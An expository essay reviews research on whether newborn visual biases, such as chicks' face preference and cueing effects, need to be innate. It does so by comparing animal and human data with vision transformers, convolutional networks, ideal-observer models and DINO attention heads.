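Chicks also learn quickly about things for which evolution can't have prepared them. In an experiment by the psychologist Justin Wood, each chick spent its first week in a chamber whose only object was a computer-generated shape, which rotated through 60° on a screen. In the second week, the chick saw that shape from various angles on one wall and an unfamiliar shape on the other. Chicks imprint on the first object they live with, treating it as a companion, so spending more time near the old shape showed that they recognised it. They recognised it from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint.

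*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) tested whether a vision transformer could learn the same thing as the chicks from the same surroundings. Pandey, Wood and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around in it, turning and tilting its head. A camera on the head took ten pictures a second, each 64 by 64 pixels. They collected 80,000 pictures, a little over two hours of viewing, for each of the real chicks' four rearing conditions.

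The network had no labels during this training. It turned each picture into a vector z, and its loss rewarded it for giving similar vectors to pictures taken within the same 300 milliseconds. With sim(a, b) for the similarity of two vectors, the loss for the picture at time t was:

−log [ (exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the other pictures in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss falls when a picture's vector moves closer to those of the next two pictures and further from the rest. An object usually stays in view from one moment to the next while its image changes, so the network learns to give similar vectors to different views of it.

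To test recognition, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two shapes apart. When they trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the remaining one, all the networks did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest, with one attention head and one layer, scored lower than the others. When they trained the classifier on only one range, the networks roughly matched the chicks.

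Pandey and colleagues compared untrained networks with others trained on 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000 pictures, and recognition improved with each increase. Larger networks did not need more pictures than smaller ones. Convolutional networks trained with a similar objective did about 7% better than the transformers, possibly because they have more spatial structure built in.

The researchers conclude that vision transformers do not need more data than newborn brains. They estimate that if a brain learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and the animal is awake half the time, it receives about 430,000 images on its first day. At that rate, a chick receives about 3 million images in a week. The network had only 80,000 distinct images, but it went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to make this comparison,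 and they matched the surroundings rather than the number of images.

The test was also easier for the network in one respect. Its classifier learned from thousands of labelled pictures of both shapes, whereas a chick got no labels and had never seen the unfamiliar shape before the test. The researchers also ran a version without labels, which scored above chance, but the close match with the chicks comes from the version with labels.

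The networks' attention also changed with training. The researchers mapped which pixels activated each attention head in the last layer and judged by eye that different heads had come to respond to whole objects, parts of objects, the floor and depth, although the loss had no term for any of these. They suggest that the smallest network did worse because its one head had to respond to all of them, but they did not measure the specialisation or test this explanation.

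The chamber contained only one object, so the chick did not need an attentional bias to select which object to learn about. An ordinary chick has a hen, other chicks and a farmyard to look at, and it is in danger if it imprints on the wrong thing, such as a bucket. According to a press release about the face recordings from the University of Trento, learning would be impossible without innate mechanisms to support it, because trial and error would take too long and risk too many mistakes. The simulation shows that a general learning procedure can learn to recognise an object without built-in knowledge of objects, but the experimenters had already chosen the object.

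### Networks trained on retinal waves

A chick that hatches in the dark has already had activity in its visual system. Before birth or hatching, cells in the retina fire in spontaneous bursts that spread across it. These bursts, called retinal waves, do not depend on light, and the developing brain can learn from them.

In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks, to make videos containing 160,000 images. They used the videos to train small vision transformers with four, five or six layers and the same number of attention heads. The networks were again trained to give similar vectors to images from the same 300 milliseconds and different vectors to images further apart in time. The researchers then froze the networks and looked for three features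 of newborn visual systems.

To test for sensitivity to edges, they showed the networks stripes at ten angles and measured how similar the responses to each pair were. In a layer that is sensitive to edges, responses should become less similar as the difference between the angles grows. Untrained networks showed no such pattern in any layer, but after training it was strong in the early layers.

The test for shape used objects that combined four shapes with four colours. The untrained networks responded most similarly to objects of the same colour, and the trained ones to objects of the same shape, especially in later layers. The third feature was the size of the receptive field, the part of the image that affects a unit's response. In newborn monkeys and humans, receptive fields get larger from one visual area to the next. They were about the same size in every layer of the untrained networks,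 but grew from layer to layer in the trained ones. All three effects became stronger as the number of training images increased from 10,000 to 160,000.

As a control, the researchers trained networks on the same waves but shuffled the 300-millisecond windows and the images within them, so that the waves no longer moved smoothly. These networks resembled untrained ones on all three measures.

The control shows that these networks learned from the movement of the waves, but not that movement is necessary for this kind of learning. With the order scrambled, the objective trains the network to find what unrelated images have in common, which leaves little to learn. Other methods don't need the order. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, used an algorithm that searches for an efficient code for single images, and it learned responses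 like those of the primary visual cortex from simulated spontaneous activity.

Pandey and colleagues argue that if learning before birth is enough to produce this organisation, we need not suppose that genes have a central role in guiding it. This goes further than the evidence, because a simulation can show that learning could produce the organisation, but not that it does so in a real brain. Genes also help to build the retina that makes the waves, and the brain's learning rule would have to come from somewhere. In the simulation, the researchers supplied both. They also cut the images into patches, which builds in some preference for nearness.

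Physical salience depends partly on edge detectors. If retinal waves can train them, some of the visual processing that makes things stand out to a newborn could be learned before birth. A preference for faces requires more than edge detectors. The researchers did not test for this preference in either the networks trained in the virtual chamber or those trained on retinal waves. A simple test would be to show the wave-trained networks three dots in a head shape, upright and upside down, and compare their responses.

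### Learning a face preference from internal patterns

Retinal waves spread across the retina in moving patches that do not obviously resemble two eyes above a mouth. A network could learn about edges from them, because a wave has a front, but it is hard to see how it would learn about faces.

The computer scientists James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen proposed that the brain might generate more specific patterns before birth, perhaps during sleep. Their simulated visual system learned from internally generated patterns of three dots arranged like a face, and afterwards responded more strongly to faces. Reynolds and Roth cite this kind of modelling as showing that internally generated input could influence newborns' bias towards faces. They recommend it because experiments on prenatal visual experience in humans are so impractical.

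In this account, the newborn's preference is learned, and the same brain areas can keep learning from real faces after birth. But the training patterns already contained information about faces. If evolution shaped whatever generates the three dots, it built in a set of examples instead of a detector. The proposal makes it easier to see how a developing brain could acquire a face template, but it leaves open where the three dots come from. Recording such patterns in a fetus or an unhatched chick would strongly support it.

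### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Another possibility is that some selectivity for faces needs neither learning nor a template. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the convolutional network AlexNet with random, untrained weights. They showed it 200 pictures from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The pictures were similar across categories in brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories.

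On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed. With so many units, some would pass by chance, but these also responded more to new faces from other collections. They responded less to scrambled or upside-down faces, so they were not just detecting a local feature such as an eye. In one analysis, a classifier trained on 465 face-selective units separated faces from other objects about as well as one trained on the whole layer.

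Random weights can produce units selective for a category because each unit in a late layer combines the outputs of many earlier units, which combine the outputs of units before them, with a simple non-linear step each time. Among tens of thousands of random combinations, a few happen to match what a category's pictures have in common. This works best for categories whose members look similar to each other and different from everything else. Baek and colleagues found that the more tightly a category's pictures clustered in the network's responses, the more units were selective for it (r = 0.59).

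Faces are not special on this account. The same analysis that used 465 face-selective units also used 772 units selective for horns. When the researchers tested 1,000 object categories, they found selective units for 39, including gazania, a kind of daisy. An animal with such a network would have no more reason to look at faces than at horns.

After training on pictures that included a labelled category of faces, the network had fewer face-selective units than before, but they were more sharply tuned. After training on pictures with few or no faces, the remaining units were less selective, and the network was worse at detecting faces. Xu and colleagues found that AlexNet develops units that prefer faces even when its training pictures contain none, but some of that preference may have existed before training instead of coming from what the network learned about other objects.

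The number of face-selective units also depends on how researchers count them. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four standard measures in another convolutional network, including the test that Baek and colleagues used. In a trained network, one measure classed up to 20% of units as face-selective, while the others never went above 3%. From the middle layers onwards, the measures agreed less with each other in an untrained network than in a trained one. The measures were also poor guides to which parts of the trained network mattered for recognising faces, as tested by removing those parts. A count of face-selective units in an untrained network is therefore a weak basis for claims about what newborn brains contain. These findings don't refute the 2021 result, since the networks were different and the units in that study did respond to new faces.

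These units are also not an attentional prior, because nothing in AlexNet favours faces for further processing. Researchers had to train a classifier on labelled pictures to detect faces from the units' activity. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), networks trained only on objects were worse with upside-down faces and sensitive to face-like patterns in other things, as people are, but only after the researchers had trained the last layer on faces. In both cases, general features carry enough information to detect a face. A chick also has to turn towards the face it detects, so an explanation of its preference has to include how detection leads to turning.

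### When innate biases are also learned

The models of learning before birth show that the brain can learn from activity it generates itself, so newborns may have learned without visual experience. *How to grow a self*, a paper on how the brain comes to represent the self, gives a common argument that overlooks this possibility. The argument is that newborns' internal model of a face must be genetically encoded, because they can detect faces despite having had hardly any visual experience in the womb.

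Albert and colleagues call this "innate learning" and suggest that the visual system applies one strategy first to spontaneous activity and then to what the eyes see. A feature acquired this way is innate in the sense used here, but it is also learned, because activity changed the connections that produce it. It is therefore more useful to ask where the information in a newborn's bias came from than whether the bias is innate or learned.

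The candidate explanations make different predictions about faces. If genes specify the wiring of a face detector, a chick that can see well enough should prefer faces even if its retinal activity before hatching was abnormal. If the chick learns the preference from internal patterns, changing those patterns should change the preference. If the preference comes from random wiring, different chicks should have different preferences, and it would be a coincidence that most of them approach a face. The chicks' consistency is therefore evidence against random wiring as the whole explanation, although evolution could have connected a few accidentally useful neurons to the circuits that control approach.

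Altering the retinal waves of chick embryos and then testing the hatchlings with faces would help separate the first two. If the hatchlings still preferred faces, they could not have learned the preference from the waves. The absence of a preference would be harder to interpret, because the visual system needs spontaneous activity to develop properly, and a chick with poor vision might have no preference for anything.

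## A convolutional network that learned to use a spatial cue

In Posner's experiment, people do better when the target appears at the cued place. Psychologists have usually explained this cueing effect with a mechanism that directs a limited mental resource to that place. But a small convolutional network with no attention mechanism developed the same effect when researchers trained it to find a target. The effect therefore doesn't require such a mechanism, which makes it weaker evidence that the brain has one built in.

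### The task and the network

In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024) trained the network to report whether a noisy image contained a tilted line. Half the images had a line, on either the left or the right. A box also appeared on one side, and when there was a line, the box surrounded it 80% of the time. So if both sides looked equally likely to contain a line, the line was four times as likely to be inside the box as on the other side.

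The network had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, so these layers can easily combine information from the two sides of the image. The network had no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. UC Santa Barbara's *AI learns to pay covert attention* explains that the box was simply part of the picture, and the researchers gave the network no information about what the box meant. The network learned end-to-end to reduce its errors in detecting the line.

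After training, the network detected lines inside the box more accurately than lines outside it. It also reproduced two other well-known effects: its accuracy fell as the number of distracting items increased, and it found targets more easily in layouts that had repeatedly predicted where the target would be. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the networks with 18 people on each task and reports that the networks fitted the human results better than a mathematically optimal observer did.

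Making the network smaller did not change the size of the cueing effect. If the effect came from a shortage of processing units, it should have grown. This is evidence against a resource explanation for the network, although the task is so simple that even the smaller networks may have had units to spare.

### Cueing without a limited resource

Researchers knew long before these networks why a cue can help even when processing has no limit. *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm* (Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey, 2002) describes an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible decision from noisy information. This observer examines both places equally well and calculates the evidence for a target at each one as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the response at that place if a target is there, divided by its probability if no target is there.

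Suppose that the response x varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and that a target raises its average from 0 to d′. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the evidence at one place is:

LR = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

With d′ = 1, a response of about 1.6 gives evidence of 3, and a response of about −0.2 gives evidence of 0.5. The observer then weights each place by the probability that a target, if there is one, will be there:

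total evidence = 0.8 × cued evidence + 0.2 × uncued evidence

Now suppose that the evidence is 3 at the target and 0.5 at the other place, whether or not the cue is right.

| Trial | Cued evidence | Uncued evidence | Total using the cue | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Cue is wrong | 0.5 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.75 |

Because a target is present on half the trials, a total of 2.5 means the odds of a target are 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%, while a total of 1.0 means a probability of 50%. The observer is therefore more likely to report the target when the cue is right, even though it processes the target equally well when the cue is wrong. With equal weights the difference disappears, but the observer no longer benefits from knowing that the cue is usually right.

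A simpler version of the task shows how much accuracy there is to gain. In Eckstein, Mack and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking human visual attention*, a target is always present and the observer has to choose which of two places contains it. The best rule is to choose the cued place if

x_c + (1/d′) ln(p_c/p_u) > x_u

where x_c and x_u are the responses at the cued and uncued places, and p_c and p_u are the probabilities of a target there. This amounts to giving the cued place a head start. With d′ = 1 and a cue that is right 75% of the time, the head start is about 1.1. The observer chooses correctly on 93% of trials when the cue is right and 47% when it is wrong, or 82% overall. Without the cue it would be right 76% of the time. The loss on misleading trials is the price of a strategy that does better on average, so a cost at the uncued place is not by itself a sign that the observer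 has run out of resources.

In the same work, people, monkeys and honeybees all relied on the cue less than the ideal observer would have. The gap between trials with right and wrong cues averaged 30 to 41 percentage points for four people and about 24 and 19 points for two monkeys. Honeybees, which have about a million neurons and no cortex, showed a smaller effect when choosing between two boxes. A cueing effect therefore does not require a primate brain, but the bees had learned during training where to expect sugar, so their behaviour is not evidence that the effect is innate.

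A change in the weights could explain human cueing, but attention could also improve the quality of the evidence at the cued place, for instance by making the brain's filter for the target more precise. Eckstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that a model of the second kind could produce an effect of the same size. To separate the two explanations, they had four people look for a small increase in contrast at one of two places in images with random noise. They then averaged the noise from trials on which a person reported a target that wasn't there, to find which patterns of light and dark the person had mistaken for a target.

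If attention had sharpened the filter, the averages from the two places should have had different shapes. The researchers found no significant difference in shape, but the pattern was stronger at the cued place. This is the expected result if people processed both places in the same way and gave more weight to one. It is direct evidence for the weighting account in people, though only for one simple task.

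### What the network's units learned

The ideal observer explains why using the cue helps, but not how a network does it. In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein measured how the responses of all 1.8 million units in ten separately trained networks changed when a line or a box appeared on either side.

In the early layers, units responded to one small part of the image, and to the line or the box but not both. Units tuned jointly to the line and the box were most common in the first fully connected layer. Chapman and Denison's (2025) commentary, *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, attributes much of the cueing effect to these joint units. Because lines usually came with boxes, the network developed units for the combination. Those units were of little use when a line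 appeared without a box around it, and accuracy fell.

Some units combined information from the two sides in ways that physiologists had not reported. Srivastava and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in existing mouse recordings from the superior colliculus, the structure whose responses to faces are at issue in newborns.

| Type of unit | How it responds | Present in the mouse recordings |
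|---|---|---|
| Cue-excitatory | More active when the cue is present | Yes, as already known |
| Cue-inhibitory | Less active when the cue is present | Yes |
| Location-summation | Adds together signals from both sides | Yes |
| Location-opponent | Excited by signals on one side, inhibited by signals on the other | Yes |
| Mixed | Adds target signals from both sides but treats the cue as an opponent unit does | No |

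Location-summation units can do roughly what the ideal observer does, adding up evidence from both sides with more weight on the cued one. The ideal observer has no equivalent of the opponent or mixed units, or of another mechanism, which depends on the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Convolutional networks apply this function to a unit's total input, setting it to zero if it is negative.

A ReLU can make a unit more sensitive to a target. Suppose a line adds 1 to a unit's input, a box adds 1, and the unit has a fixed offset of −1.5. Without a box, the total is −0.5 with a line and −1.5 without one. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the unit's output carries no information about the line. With a box, the totals are 0.5 and −0.5, so the unit responds only if there is a line. The box makes the unit sensitive to the line, although the network has no separate attention signal.

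Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022) made the mouse recordings and concluded, in *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, that the cue increased activity at the cued place and did not suppress it at the other. The new analysis does not necessarily contradict this, because an average over many neurons can hide a minority that behave differently. Leading researchers to overlooked neurons in existing data is a real success for the network. But opponent cells, such as those excited by red light and inhibited by green, are common elsewhere in vision, so finding them in the colliculus is only modest evidence that mice solve the task as the network does. The missing mixed type is evidence that the two differ, and UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types* suggests that brains may have biological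 constraints that the network lacks.

The mice had also practised their visual task. *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus* reports that the cue's influence on neurons in the deep layers of the colliculus grew as the mice got better at the task. The researchers measured this influence while two identical striped patches were on the screen, so the difference could not come from what the mice were seeing at that moment. So at least some of what physiologists record as attention in trained animals is learned.

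### Instructions, earlier cues and later cues

Chapman and Denison accept that this kind of learning may explain results from heavily trained animals, and perhaps some effects of long experience in people. They doubt that it can explain human attention in general.

One reason is that people can follow a new instruction without training. Someone who learns that their taxi is red can immediately look for red, and people can attend to a place without knowing what will appear there. Units tuned to a particular combination of box and line can't do either.

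Eckstein and colleagues argued in 2013 that the weights in their model can come from verbal instruction as well as from training. The 2024 network also responded to new examples of cues that were not in its training data. The same laboratory later combined a convolutional network with a language encoder that other researchers had already trained on text (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026, *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*). During training, phrases such as "focus on the bottom" correctly indicated the target's location 80% of the time. The network could then use words that had not appeared in that training as cues.

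With four possible places, valid phrases raised the correct detection rate by 22 percentage points in the networks and 35 points in 11 people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Skaza and colleagues found a closer match with two places, where the gain was about 10 points for both networks and people. In both cases, an indirect phrase such as "ignore 3 o'clock" had less effect than a direct one.

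This answers part of the objection. The network can follow a new phrase for a place because the encoder represents it similarly to phrases from training. But the network had already learned in training that phrases predict places and that the target is a tilted line. A person can be told to look for a red car instead, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the network could switch to a new task in the same way. The people in the four-place experiment also behaved as if the cue were right more than 90% of the time. This overreliance is hard to explain as learning the task's actual statistics, and may reflect a habit of trusting instructions.

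Another difference is that people can use a cue or instruction that is no longer visible, whereas the basic network received the box and the line together. Srivastava and colleagues reply that their results also hold for cues that precede the target, including cues at the centre of the image. However, a network whose signals run only forwards keeps nothing from one input to the next, so it can use an earlier cue only if something delivers that cue along with the later image. The ideal-observer calculation works whenever the cue arrives, but an animal must also remember the cue until the target appears, and the network does not explain where that memory comes from.

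Chapman and Denison's most serious objection comes from experiments with two cues. An early cue shows where the target will probably be. After the display, a response cue shows with certainty which place the person has to judge. The ideal observer should then give that place a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. If the evidence there is 3, the total is 3 wherever the early cue pointed, so the early cue should make no difference. But people still do better at the place it marked and worse elsewhere.

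Weighting the evidence at the moment of decision can't explain this result. The early cue must have changed the quality of the evidence, or how much of it the person retained until the response cue arrived. Srivastava and colleagues agree that their network would not be expected to show the effect, because using an early cue that a later one made redundant would not improve its performance in training. Eckstein and colleagues accepted in 2013 that cues sometimes help more than a model with unlimited capacity predicts. They see these benefits as additional to weighting, which they still consider a core mechanism.

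The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much of human attention each process explains. In *In defense of attention*, Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025) argue more broadly against Rosenholtz that changes in how people decide cannot replace selection in perception. Eckstein's laboratory is also cautious about extending its results, and UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025) leaves open whether this simple kind of emergent attention accounts for everything people do.

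### When to call a cueing effect built in

Training on a task's statistics can produce a cueing effect, so the effect alone is not evidence of a built-in attention mechanism. But the network shows only that learning is sufficient. Animals could have evolved a rule for weighting evidence by its probability, and they would then show the same effect with much less training. Whether the effect depends on limited resources is a separate question. An innate rule might not need such a limit, and an animal with an innate limit might still have to learn where to direct its resources.

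A better test uses a cue that carries no information. If the box is right half the time, the ideal observer gives both places equal weight and the cueing effect disappears. If it is right 20% of the time, the weights reverse, and the total in the earlier example would be 1.0 for a target inside the box and 2.5 for one outside it. A person who still detected targets better inside the box would have a bias that did not come from the statistics of the task.

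People seem to have an involuntary response to cues that differs from their voluntary one. *Selective Visual Attention, Alive and Well!* (Carrasco, Eckstein and Nobre, 2025) reports that briefly disrupting early visual cortex with magnetic pulses eliminated the effects of involuntary attention, while disrupting an area near the front of the brain significantly reduced the effects of voluntary attention. The network has no such division, so it is a better model of learning to use an informative cue than of being drawn to a sudden flash.

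Researchers disagree about what uninformative cues do. Kerzel, Zarian and Souto (2009) argue that these cues have their effects after perception, because they rarely improve accuracy in experiments where informative cues clearly do. Even a reliable effect could be learned rather than innate, since sudden changes often matter in everyday life and adults have had years to learn this before the experiment. One could train a network on ordinary video, where sudden changes often precede something important, and then test it with uninformative flashes. If it detected targets better where a flash had appeared, experience outside the experiment could explain the human effect too.

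## Vision transformers compared with human gaze

The cueing experiments tested covert attention with only a few possible target places. Someone watching a film can look anywhere on the screen, yet most viewers look at much the same places at the same moments. *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) tested whether vision transformers trained without gaze data would pick out those places too.

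Thirty-six networks learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, which people have sorted into 1,000 categories. Half learned to name each photograph's category. The other half learned with DINO ("self-distillation with no labels"), a method that uses the photographs but not the categories. Each half contained six networks with four layers, six with eight and six with twelve.

The comparison relies on the class token, an extra vector that the network processes alongside the image patches but that doesn't represent any part of the image. In every layer, self-attention adds information from the patches to this token, and the network's final output is computed from it. The token's attention weights show which patches each head draws on, so they are the network's closest equivalent to a gaze.

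### How DINO trains a network

DINO trains a network to give the same output for different pieces of one photograph. It uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, and repeats these steps:

1. It cuts random crops from a photograph. Some are large, covering at least half of the image, and the others are smaller.
2. The student receives all the crops, and the teacher receives only the large ones.
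3. Each network turns each crop into a set of probabilities for 65,536 categories, which have no meaning at the start.
4. The loss compares the student's probabilities for one crop with the teacher's for another, and training adjusts the student to reduce it.
5. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, so the teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student.

If the teacher gives category k the probability Pₜ(k) and the student gives it Pₛ(k), the loss is:

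−Σₖ Pₜ(k) log Pₛ(k)

DINO's training loss is low when the student network gives a high probability to the categories that the teacher network favours. It would also be low if both networks chose the same category for every photograph. DINO prevents this by centring, which subtracts from each of the teacher's category scores its average over recent photographs, so a category that scores highly for everything loses its advantage. Centring alone would push the teacher towards equal probabilities for all categories, so DINO also sharpens the teacher's output, making high probabilities higher and low ones lower. Together, centring and sharpening keep the teacher's output confident for each photograph and varied across photographs.

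A small crop might show only a wheel or an ear, but the student has to match the teacher's output for most of the picture. This favours features that identify the main object from any part of it. The loss has no term for attention, so any preference for objects or faces is a by-product.

### Measuring the distance from human gaze

The first set of gaze recordings came from 104 people watching a 77-second video made of 12 short clips, all with human characters. Half of the viewers were autistic and half had developed typically, with 27 adults and 25 children in each group. The second set came from 63 adults, who each watched about 40 film clips from a pool of 200. Each of these clips lasted 30 seconds.

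The networks received the videos one frame at a time. For each head, the researchers smoothed the class token's attention map and took its highest point as the head's "gaze". They measured the difference between any two viewers, whether people or heads, as the median distance between their gaze points over the whole video. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the people as points in a space, so that the distances between points matched these differences as closely as possible. The centre of the space represents the typical human viewing pattern, and a head's distance from it measures how far the head departs from that pattern.

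The typical adults clustered near the centre. Yamamoto and colleagues compared them with the five best heads of each network and found that the 12-layer DINO networks were the only group not significantly further out (p = 0.10). The smaller DINO networks, the networks trained with labels, the typical children, both autistic groups and an older model that predicts gaze from simple visual salience were all further out. The networks trained with labels were further from the centre than the DINO networks in every comparison. The architecture and photographs were the same, so the training method must have caused that difference.

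### Heads for key points, figures and backgrounds

The match with people was best in the later layers but not in the last ones. In the 12-layer DINO networks, the typical head came closest to human gaze in layers 8 and 9. The researchers took 144 heads from two late layers of the 8-layer and 12-layer DINO networks and sorted them by the similarity of their attention maps. They fell into three groups:

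- 24 heads (17%) concentrated on key points within figures, such as the eyes of the main character.
- 92 heads (64%) covered whole figures, with sharp outlines.
- 28 heads (19%) covered the background.

The key-point heads were the closest to human gaze. In three clips, the researchers marked the position of every face and measured how much of the time each viewer looked at its parts:

| Median share of viewing time | Key-point heads | Typical adults | Typical children |
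|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Mouth | 32% | 12% | 19% |
| Whole face | 92% | 65% | 66% |

These heads closely match adults' attention to eyes but attend to faces much more than people do. They also attended to the faces of animals 85% of the time. They respond to more than faces, since in artificial displays with no faces they picked out the one item that differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation.

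To explain how a network could come to favour faces without any labels, the researchers examined 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They found a recognisable human face in 98 and an animal with a recognisable head in 388, so nearly half of the pictures contained a face of some kind. The information in knowing whether something is present, if it appears in a share p of pictures, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

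Knowing whether a photograph contains a given feature provides the most information, one bit, when half the photographs contain it. Human faces alone would provide about 0.46 bits, and human and animal faces together almost exactly one. Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that DINO developed face detectors for this reason. The argument is weak because any other feature present in half the photographs, such as grass, would be equally informative. It could be tested by training DINO without the pictures that contain faces, as Xu and colleagues did with AlexNet.

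### How far the match goes

The main comparison used only the five heads closest to human gaze, which makes the networks look more human than they are as a whole. A 12-layer network has 72 heads to choose from and a four-layer network has only 24, so deeper networks would have an advantage even if their heads were no better on average. This advantage can't explain the difference between DINO and training with labels, because both had the same number of heads. The chosen heads' match with human gaze also wasn't just chance on one short video. Across all heads, the distance from human gaze on the first set of clips correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with the distance on film dramas in the second set. Still, a person has only one gaze, and nothing in the network identifies the key-point heads as the ones to compare with it.

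The p-value of 0.10 is also weaker support than it looks, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same. It includes a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the original value by the number of comparisons. If there were about ten comparisons, the original value was about 0.01, which suggests a real difference between the networks and the adults. It is safer to say that these networks came close to adult gaze than that they equalled it.

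Taking only the peak of each attention map discards most of the information in it. A head that puts 90% of its weight on a face gets the same score as one that puts 10% there and spreads the rest thinly. The peak resembles a fixation only because this method reduces the map to a single point.

People also chose what would stand out in the material. Film directors frame and light their shots to direct viewers' eyes, often to a face, and photographers usually make their subject prominent. The match was weaker for cartoons and weaker still for nature films, where the older salience model came closer to people than it had before. The networks processed each frame separately, so they couldn't follow a story. In one six-second clip of two boys talking, the adult viewers switched between the boys' faces four times, almost in unison, while the key-point heads mostly stayed on the larger face.

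Later work supports a partial match for pictures without people. In *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation*, Carrasco, González-Martín and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people looking at 20 woven bags and ginger jars, and compared it with the attention of the 12 heads of a DINO network. One head matched human gaze best on all four measures, and two others differed from it the most. All the heads attended more to the object than to the background, but the network's attention was more spread out than human gaze.

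DINO's attention also tends to fall on informative places. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) hid most of each photograph and revealed only the regions with the most attention, one after another. A classifier kept most of its accuracy, and it did better with these regions than with regions chosen by models that predict human gaze. But the classifier used DINO's features, so the test favoured regions useful to DINO. The result may also mean that people look at some things for reasons other than identifying the main object.

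Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that DINO's learning resembles a newborn's, because it needs no labels and its crops are a little like the views from successive eye movements. But the crops are random, while a baby's gaze determines what it sees next. The networks also went through the photographs 300 times, about 380 million presentations in total, whereas newborns turn towards faces within minutes of birth. Some of the networks' heads did acquire a very strong preference for faces without having one built in, but these differences make that better evidence that experience could produce adult habits of looking than that it could produce the newborn's bias.

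### Attention to empty background

Unlike vision transformers trained with DINO, many others give far more attention to a few patches of plain background than to the objects. This pattern has no obvious counterpart in human gaze.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, discovered the pattern while investigating DINOv2, a successor to DINO. An algorithm called LOST could use DINO's features to locate objects in photographs, but it worked poorly with DINOv2's, even though DINOv2 was better at most other tasks. They found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2's output had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches were mostly in uniform areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Similar patches appeared in networks trained with labels or captions, but not in the original DINO.

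To find out what the long vectors contained, they trained simple linear models to predict various things from the vector of a single patch:

| What the model had to predict | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from a high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The image's ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
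| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The vectors contained less information about their own part of the picture and more about the whole. For example, the vector for a patch of plain background could be used to identify the type of car in the photograph. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained networks learn which patches are redundant and reuse their vectors to store and process global information.

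To give the network somewhere else to store information, they added a few learned vectors, called registers, to the patches at the input and discarded them at the end. In networks trained this way, the high-norm patches disappeared. One register was enough to clean the attention maps, but they used four. On one standard set of photographs, LOST's success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35% to 55%. With a network trained on captions, it fell slightly, from 39% to 37%, so cleaner maps don't always make objects easier to find. Some later designs include registers as standard, and *ViT-5* (2026) has four by default.

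A person who stares at a blank wall loses the sharp view of everything else. Because a vision transformer has no fovea, it loses little more than information about the wall itself when it attends to the wall, and that information is expendable.

This complicates comparisons with gaze. If a network stores information in a background patch, its attention map may peak there even when the rest of the map follows the objects. Some of the networks that Yamamoto's team trained with labels may have scored badly for this reason, in which case part of DINO's advantage came from where the networks stored information rather than which parts of the image they prioritized. Repeating the comparison with registers in both kinds of network would show how much of the difference remains.

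### What causes the background patches

Later work has revealed more about how these patches arise than about why. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced them to a very small part of the network. In one network trained on captions, fewer than ten units in the sixth layer were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. By changing where these units were active, the researchers could move the high-norm vectors to any part of the image, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart.

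They used this to clean the maps without retraining. They added one blank vector to the input and moved the activity of these units into it, which removed the high-norm patches from the image. Accuracy at naming objects stayed the same, but it dropped by about 20% when they switched the units off instead. So the network needs the activity of these units, but it doesn't matter where in the image that activity occurs. The location of an attention peak can therefore be almost irrelevant to how the network works out its answer.

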